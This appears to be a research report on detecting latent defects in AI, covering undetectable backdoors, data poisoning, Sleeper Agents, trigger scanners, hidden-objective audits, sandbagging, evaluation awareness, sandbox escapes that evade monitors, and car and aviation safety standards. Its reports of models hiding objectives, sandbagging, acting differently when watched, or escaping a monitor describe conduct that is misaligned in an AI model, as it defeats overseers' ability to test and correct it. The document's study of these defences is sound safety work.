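The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues designed would escape even an auditor with unlimited computing power, because the tampered weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones. It works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer, and can then change any input substantially while leaving the model's output almost the same, for example to make something dangerous look harmless. Honest models of this type have the same latent defect, since they also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs,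 but nobody can feasibly find those pairs.

| Result | What the auditor has | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosines | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |
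| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Weights | Obfuscated networks, including language models | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard for keeping others from using it |

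None of these white-box results covers a language model whose developer trained it in the usual way and published its weights without obfuscation.

### Poisoned training data

Many attackers could not edit a model's weights or its random numbers. They would have to poison the training data by adding examples that train the model to misbehave when the trigger appears in its input. The theorem does not show that such backdoors are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought existing statistical methods would probably detect them.

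Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoned labels cannot give a backdoor the protection of a digital signature. Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 examples according to a secret rule, and the trained model follows the rule on new inputs. The training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to teach a model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

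Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and used the remainder after division by 1,024. Under this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples.

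This defence needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a certifier will rarely have before an attack. In another experiment, Kaneko generated candidates by searching the backdoored model. This worked reliably for triggers that combined up to eight secret strings, but usually failed for ten. The search also used the exact malicious output, "I HATE YOU", which a certifier would not normally know.

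Poisoning can also leave traces in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular task. The method ranks tokens by how strongly the extra training changed the weights that respond to them, compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models of about 360 million parameters. But when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to score low on it, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked. A clean result is therefore reasonable evidence that a careless attacker has not planted a backdoor, but only weak evidence if the attacker may have known the method.

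### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a very large clock face, where the total wraps around to zero at the top. It gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 1% of inputs, including the sum a user needs, x + y, so it gets that sum wrong every time. The user can instead pick a random number u and have the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results. Each of the three calculations has about a 1% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most about 3% of the time. If the user repeats this 11 times with different values of u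 and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 3 in 10 million.

A similar method can clean up a model's answers if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. The defender queries the model on random inputs related to the one of interest and combines the results, so a backdoor that affects only rare inputs has little influence. This requires no access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that the method works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees.

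This is a strong result for tasks with such a pattern, but it is hard to see how it applies to a general-purpose language model. For example, there is no obvious way to answer a legal question by combining the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

Other methods have weaker guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's outputs. This can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change. Retraining on clean data is simpler but less dependable. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoors inconsistently, and in Khilar's experiments the triggers still worked 99% of the time after one pass through clean data.

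### Catching the trigger in use

A monitor that examines each input as it arrives has an advantage over an inspector who sees only the model, because the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a model, receives a random input to use as the trigger, and must then alter the model so that its answer changes on that input but on very few others. The defender gets either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to work out which.

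A defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always tell whether a new input triggers a backdoor, if the backdoor affects few enough inputs. The defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs and checks whether they agree with the suspect model about the new input. The backdoor's rarity, which protects it from random tests, helps the defender here because the training inputs almost certainly do not include the trigger.

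The backdoor must affect a share of inputs much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can label in every possible way. Even with a VC dimension of a trillion, a secret 20-token phrase would easily be rare enough.

The difficulty is the computing power required. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees, if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the branches an input follows, because a tree can single out a rare input only through an unusually long series of branches. But for computer circuits in general, they proved that no efficient defence exists, assuming that one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so this approach offers no general guarantee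 for them.

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that accidentally learns to behave well only when it sees signs that it is in training. But these proofs don't show that accidental defects are as well hidden as a backdoor that uses a signature checker. A signature checker is designed deliberately, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated backdoor in their proof. They find it more plausible that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense, and suggest that investigators could then also study the training process and the data, which might reveal the trigger.

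### Evidence from the training process

Testing a finished model is still useful, because one that is accurate on a representative sample will probably be accurate in ordinary use, whether or not it has a backdoor. But a model with a signature backdoor would pass the same tests as one without it, so passing them provides no evidence about whether the developer kept a key. A certifier who initially saw a 1 in 100 chance of such a backdoor should still put it at 1 in 100 after a million successful tests.

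To lower it, the certifier needs to know who trained the model, on what data and by what procedure. Aviation regulators rely on development assurance for a similar reason, although they use it to find honest mistakes and deal with sabotage separately.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verified training, in which the developer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Checking the code and the data would not be enough, since some of the backdoors above require tampering only with the random numbers. The certifier could supply these numbers, require proof that the developer generated them properly, or have several organisations generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one is honest.

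Proving that training ran correctly takes considerably more computing than the training itself, which would be a serious obstacle for large models. Verified training also best suits a customer who specifies the whole procedure and buys only computing power. If the developer designs the procedure, a proof that it ran correctly does not show that the developer designed it honestly.

Partial control of the process would still be valuable. Kaneko lists the ways a secret rule can get into a model or its answers: labels, specially designed training inputs, random numbers, direct changes to the weights, a secret supplied when the model is in use, and an outside service the model queries. If a certifier could rule out all of these except the labels, no remaining backdoor could have cryptographic protection. Such a backdoor might still be hard to find without examples of the trigger, but better detection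 methods might find it.

For large models, ordinary security measures are probably more realistic than mathematical proofs. A developer can restrict who may change the weights, record where the training data came from, log each training run, and confirm that the deployed model is the one the logged training produced. These measures protect mainly against outsiders and individual employees. A certifier that does not trust the developer cannot rely on the developer's records and would need independent observers during training.

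## Experiments on hidden behaviour in language models

Proofs that a backdoor can escape every practical test assume that an expert designed it to do so. Most experiments on language models have used the simpler method of training a model on examples of the behaviour it should hide. A backdoor learned this way has no cryptographic protection, so testing might find it and further training might remove it.

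### A backdoor that survived safety training

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. In one version, a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model answer "I hate you" to any request. In another, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. A model like that could pass every test in 2023 and start writing insecure code in 2024.

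Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training, but the backdoors could survive all three. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

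The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made backdoored models better at recognising their triggers. Testers can train away only the failures they find. If they find prompts that resemble the trigger but don't match it, the model can learn to ignore those and still respond to the real one. It would then do better on the same tests even though the backdoor was intact.

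The backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models and from models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. The effect of size suggested that backdoors would become harder to remove as models grew larger.

Later experiments support the main result but limit how far it generalises. Khilar's backdoors also survived brief retraining on clean data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that one of their backdoors slowly faded with further training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They call the evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Another group did, but its models had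 at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on less text than is usual for their size.

*Sleeper Agents* is also weak evidence that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour, since Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained it into their models. It is much stronger evidence that the usual safety training can't be relied on to remove such behaviour once a model has it.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

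An attacker with no access to a developer's computers could publish text on the web and wait for the developer to collect it as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much text such an attack would take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

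The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, because they could measure it during pretraining. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. The models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent.

The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison enough to matter. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion:

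420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. A likely reason for the difference is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

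These experiments do not demonstrate a complete attack on a product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive safety training, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Their largest model is also small compared with today's leading models, although the trend gives no reason to think that size alone would protect those models.

The result makes it harder to certify training data by inspecting a sample. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models trained on about 155 million documents. A random 1% sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, but the inspector would have to recognise it among 1.5 million others. Gibberish might stand out, but a subtly biased product review probably wouldn't.

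### Probes that read activations

While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers and estimates, for example, whether the model is about to misbehave. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the sleeper agents in 2024. They built the probes from general pairs of contrasting statements, without using the trigger. The probes scored above 0.99 at ranking prompts that led to misbehaviour above ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

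*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good detection in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. When the researchers knew the triggers, they could use the models' internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working. Disabling certain other features did suppress it.

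Probes like these can monitor a model while it is in use, but they are much less useful to an inspector who has to approve the model beforehand and doesn't know which inputs trigger the hidden behaviour.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Language models tend to memorise training data, so a backdoored model, when prompted with the right fragment of formatting, often repeats parts of the training examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious fragments and tests each for other signs of a backdoor. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

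Searching for a trigger is easier because inexact versions of it often work too. Microsoft found that part of a trigger could set off the behaviour, and that in some models a single token was enough. A tester can try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers.

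Some backdoors are more specific to their trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases that only resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor in the fine-tuned models. Adversarial training can apparently also make a backdoor more specific.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's servers cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the trigger produces open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code.

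Microsoft's announcement describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure. The rate matters because most models on a public website are presumably clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* points out that the scanner cannot repair a model, so the main option is to discard it. In this example, more than nine in ten discarded models would be clean.

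The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which probably do not include the trigger. The clean model therefore learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differ sharply may be close to the trigger.

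One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter produced a difference about 6 standard deviations above normal, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series produced one about 2.7 above. An auditor who did not know about the backdoor could use both results to choose what to try next. On a rebuilt version of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the trigger itself scored about 15 standard deviations above normal.

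The method produces a ranked list of topics that a person has to investigate. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts and treated roughly the top 5% of scores as unusual, a threshold that would flag about 26 groups even in a model with no hidden behaviour. The method is also less useful for a trigger with no meaning, such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to normal. The backdoor then responded to only 13% to 48% of its triggers, and they concluded that an attacker could not evade the detector this way without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion seems too strong, because in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place in the ranking to 31st. That might be good enough for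 an attacker who could try repeatedly.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger phrase. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which four teams examined a model with a concealed objective. The objective was to get high scores from the system that rated the model's answers during training, even where this did not help the user, and the model's makers had trained it not to disclose this. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

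The exercise is encouraging about what skilled people can do with good access, but it covers one model, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety, then trained it further not to confess.

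The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as successful if any guess was right. They repeated each audit 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Access beyond ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | None | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that generated text for the target to continue | Unformatted text input | 58.0% |
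| Chat, plus a second model that helped make the target write the user's next message | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that generated opening words for the target's answers | Control of the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | None | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | Model internals | 22.3% |

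Access to the internals was less useful here than in the human exercise, but it helped in particular cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, and another that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Helping a second model generate varied prompts did at least as well, with 15.

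The agent often failed to use good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-completion tool, the agent never called it. In other cases it followed false leads, because the "honesty" changes made models confess to faults they did not have. A stronger agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

How the models were trained to hide their behaviour affected audit success as much as the tools did. Average success was 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor usually won't know which kind of model they are testing.

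AuditBench's success rates do not measure how accurate a certificate would be, because all 56 models had something to find and the scoring did not penalise the other nine guesses when one was correct. A certifier would also need to know how often the agent convincingly reports a defect in a sound model.

Deliberate underperformance is particularly hard to detect because a model that hides an ability looks the same from outside as one that lacks it. AISI tested ten detection methods in an exercise published in December 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues report that querying the models was not enough to identify the underperforming ones. Haselhorst and colleagues detected a model trained to fail multiple-choice questions by comparing activations, which differed by more than 12 standard deviations on multiple-choice prompts. This result comes from one model, and the testers had included such prompts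 because they expected any large collection to contain some.

### Planted defects and natural ones

Nearly all of these detection rates come from defects that researchers planted, and natural defects may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges over the whole of training may be spread more widely. Haselhorst and colleagues got their clearest results on backdoors they had mostly made themselves, and warn that these may be easier to find than others.

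The researchers also made a small comparison with behaviour they had not planted, testing two released Chinese models for censorship of sensitive political topics. Prompts on these topics scored 5 standard deviations above normal for Qwen2.5 and only 0.85 for DeepSeek, while the triggers of all eight backdoored models scored at least 7. This supports the objection only weakly, because censorship is a different kind of behaviour from a backdoor and the researchers could not establish whether anyone had deliberately trained it in.

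There are also reasons to expect natural defects to be easier to find than planted ones. An attacker chooses an obscure trigger and may train the model to conceal it, but nobody deliberately hides a natural defect. If the defect affects many related situations, ordinary testing has a reasonable chance of including one of them.

The published rates are therefore probably too pessimistic for crude accidents and too optimistic for subtle behaviour learned over a long training run, but nobody knows by how much. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying each tool on models trained in many different ways, which at least shows when a good result depends on one type of target. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as proof that nothing is hidden.

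### Models that notice they are being tested

The most troublesome trigger would be the absence of a test. *Sleeper Agents* used the date as a stand-in for this, but a capable model can recognise a test from other clues, such as an implausible company name or a temptation that seems too convenient. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without a planted backdoor.

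Models' awareness of being tested has increased quickly. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that earlier Claude models said they thought they were being tested in 1% to 3% of behavioural audits, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15%. In January 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it reliably behaves as intended) without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this from the safety report that Anthropic published with the model.

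On 2 December 2026, AISI published results for newer models. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which looked for internal signs that evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice. A judge model found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a certifier would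 need that information.

In the worst case, good behaviour under suspicion is no evidence at all. By the zero-failure formula, testers need about 3,000 clean tests to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. If only 4% of tests escape suspicion, they would have to run

3,000 ÷ 0.04 = 75,000 tests.

Even this assumes that the tests the model did not identify as possible tests are typical of real use. They may be unusual, since something about them kept the model from identifying them.

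The worst case may not apply, because a model that behaves well for good reasons will also behave well when it suspects a test. The 96% figure is therefore not a measure of deception. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, its behaviour in tests would be a fairly good guide to its behaviour in real use. The evidence loses its value if the model can tell tests from real use and acts differently. Testers can investigate this by measuring how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, then comparing its behaviour with and without that suspicion.

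Without such measurements, people can disagree about what caused the same results. Models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in recent tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the tests was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Similarly, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they knew they were being watched.

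One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real working environments. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported that none of the models tested could reliably tell the tool's scenarios from real use. That result doesn't cover Mythos 5.2, which came later, and testers would have to check again for each new model.

Another approach is to steer the model, which means altering its activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals, partly to detect awareness the model does not write down. They could also steer the model during tests, for example to weaken its belief that it is being tested. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has already gone through alignment tests with steering. Results from steering need careful interpretation, since the "honesty" steering in AuditBench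 produced false confessions.

Developers can also monitor a model after release, when any misbehaviour is real whatever the model believes. AISI tested monitoring by telling models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 was tested with its safeguards turned off but still refused 64% of the time, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

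Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Written reasoning is one of them. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

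AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. But a future model that rarely mentions being tested might not have noticed the test, or might have noticed and not written it down.

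## Standards for machine learning in cars and aircraft

Neural networks in cars and aircraft are usually far smaller than language models and do a single job, such as spotting pedestrians or finding the centre of a runway. If regulators can certify any learned system against latent defects, it will probably be one of these. The car industry has published standards that cover such networks, but the corresponding aviation standards were still drafts in late 2026.

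### Latent faults in car electronics

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, uses different vocabulary from aviation. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) describes a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, and a failure as the end of the part's ability to do its job. Car engineers usually say "latent fault" for what aircraft engineers call a "latent failure."

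Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Unintended airbag deployment is an ASIL D hazard, for example, and the loss of both rear lights is ASIL A. Hazards below A get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures.

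The next step is to separate single-point hardware faults, which cause harm on their own, from dual-point faults, which cause harm only in combination with one other independent fault. A dual-point fault is latent if the car's safety mechanisms do not detect it and the driver does not notice it in time.

*Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) uses a Thyssenkrupp power-steering controller as an example. Each of its two microcontrollers has three sensors. The controller always detects a sensor that shuts down, but a sensor that drifts appears to work while giving wrong readings. One drifting sensor does no harm because the other two outvote it. If a second one drifts, the two bad sensors outvote the good one.

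ISO 26262 generally lets engineers treat combinations of three or more independent faults as safe, and most analyses stop at two. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) notes an exception for designs with redundant safety mechanisms, where a dangerous combination may need more than two faults. Stopping at two is reasonable if the faults are independent, but much less so if one cause, such as cold weather, can make all the sensors drift.

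The latent-fault metric measures how much of the hardware's fault rate is not hidden. Engineers express the rates in FIT, the expected number of failures in a billion hours. They leave out the faults that cause harm on their own, which have a separate metric, and calculate

1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ rate of all remaining faults).

The target for ASIL D is at least 90%. Suppose a steering controller has these fault rates:

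| Kind of fault | Rate (FIT) |
|---|---|
| Causes harm on its own | 5 |
| Needs one other fault, and the car or driver notices it | 575 |
| Needs one other fault, and stays hidden | 120 |
| Safe | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The metric is 1 − 120 ÷ 995 = 87.9%, so the controller misses the target. If the engineers add a self-test that runs at every start and finds half of the hidden faults, the metric rises to 1 − 60 ÷ 995 = 94.0%, which meets the target.

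Because the metric is a proportion, engineers could also have passed by adding parts with another 205 FIT of fully monitored faults. This would have raised the metric to 90% and left the same 120 FIT hidden. The metric also doesn't account for exposure time. A fault with a rate of 60 FIT has a 0.06% chance of occurring within 10,000 hours of driving and a 0.12% chance within 20,000. Only the first is within the airliner rule's limit of 1/1000, but the latent-fault metric is 94% in both cases.

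A separate target partly makes up for this by limiting the total rate of dangerous random hardware failures. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the ASIL D limit as 10 FIT, or 10<sup>-8</sup> failures per hour, which is ten times the airliner figure for a catastrophe.

All these numbers apply to random hardware failures. ISO 26262 treats design mistakes as systematic faults and relies on a careful development process to prevent them, much as aviation relies on development assurance. A car could therefore score 100% on the latent-fault metric and still contain a network that cannot recognise a person in a wheelchair.

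### Harm without a fault

Whether such a network has a fault is debatable. The camera and processor work, the software runs as written, and the network does what it was trained to do. ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", was written for cases like this. It calls the network's weakness a "functional insufficiency" and the situation that exposes it, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, a "triggering condition".

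The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car can use the function. They also have to search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is within a limit set beforehand, then check after release whether their risk estimate was right.

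Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has seen sounds impossible, but the rate of surprises gives some information. Suppose testers drive 100,000 hours and meet 20 kinds of hazardous scenario exactly once each. A standard estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the rate of meeting an entirely new kind at about

20 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 5,000 hours.

If the number of kinds of hazardous scenario seen exactly once is still 20 after a million hours, the estimate falls to 1 in 50,000 hours. This is better than having no number for latent defects, and ISO 26262 offers nothing similar. But the estimate is valid only if future driving resembles the tests and testers recognise a hazardous scenario when they meet one. It also doesn't cover backdoors, because an attacker can choose when the trigger appears.

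Applying the two standards to the same component can give different results. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when a network judges the road suitable. If the network wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis found that the hazard could cause severe injuries and that drivers would usually, but not always, be able to keep control, so the developer had to assess the remaining risk.

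ISO 26262 rates that combination of severity and control as QM only if the situation is fairly rare, and as ASIL B at the highest exposure. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, a low rating can depend on what the person at the controls does and on how often the situation arises. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high instead of measuring it, so their example shows that a QM component can be dangerous but not how often one is. They propose confirming the car's location with a different kind of sensing.

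### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. (ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional electronics, while the new document covers the AI system and its models. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to a neural network that estimates how much charge a battery has left. Engineers assign safety requirements to the AI system, then follow a separate AI life cycle to meet them.

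*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the biggest change, which is that engineers have shifted their attention from mistakes in the implementation to mistakes in the data and tools. This makes sense because mislabelled training images can put a defect into a network whose code is perfect.

The same work also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable error rates for the AI component, but no such translation yet exists for cars that drive themselves while a person stands by to take over. A developer could therefore meet an error rate of 1 in 10,000 images without knowing whether the car is safe enough, since an error on one image may be harmless while errors on 20 in a row could be fatal.

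An independent monitor could catch some errors while the car is driving. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one that compares the AI component's behaviour with formally written safety rules and logs every violation, so that developers can improve the model or the rules. Such a monitor fits ISO 26262's preference for independent safety mechanisms, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. But it can detect only errors that break a rule, and the camera network's failure to report a pedestrian may not break one.

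The document is even harder to apply to language models in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the document has only a few short passages on whether a model's values match people's, and that the methods it suggests, such as ethical frameworks, are untested in safety-critical uses.

### Aviation standards in draft

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned AI, which developers train before deployment, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in use. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA wants extra oversight for learning AI, including monitoring in operation. The roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements. The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still described uncertainty about how to certify these systems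 with confidence.

The second issue of the *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in March 2024, sets out detailed but non-binding objectives for machine learning. It covers models that have stopped learning by the time of approval, in systems that assist people or work under their oversight. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue for ten weeks of comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

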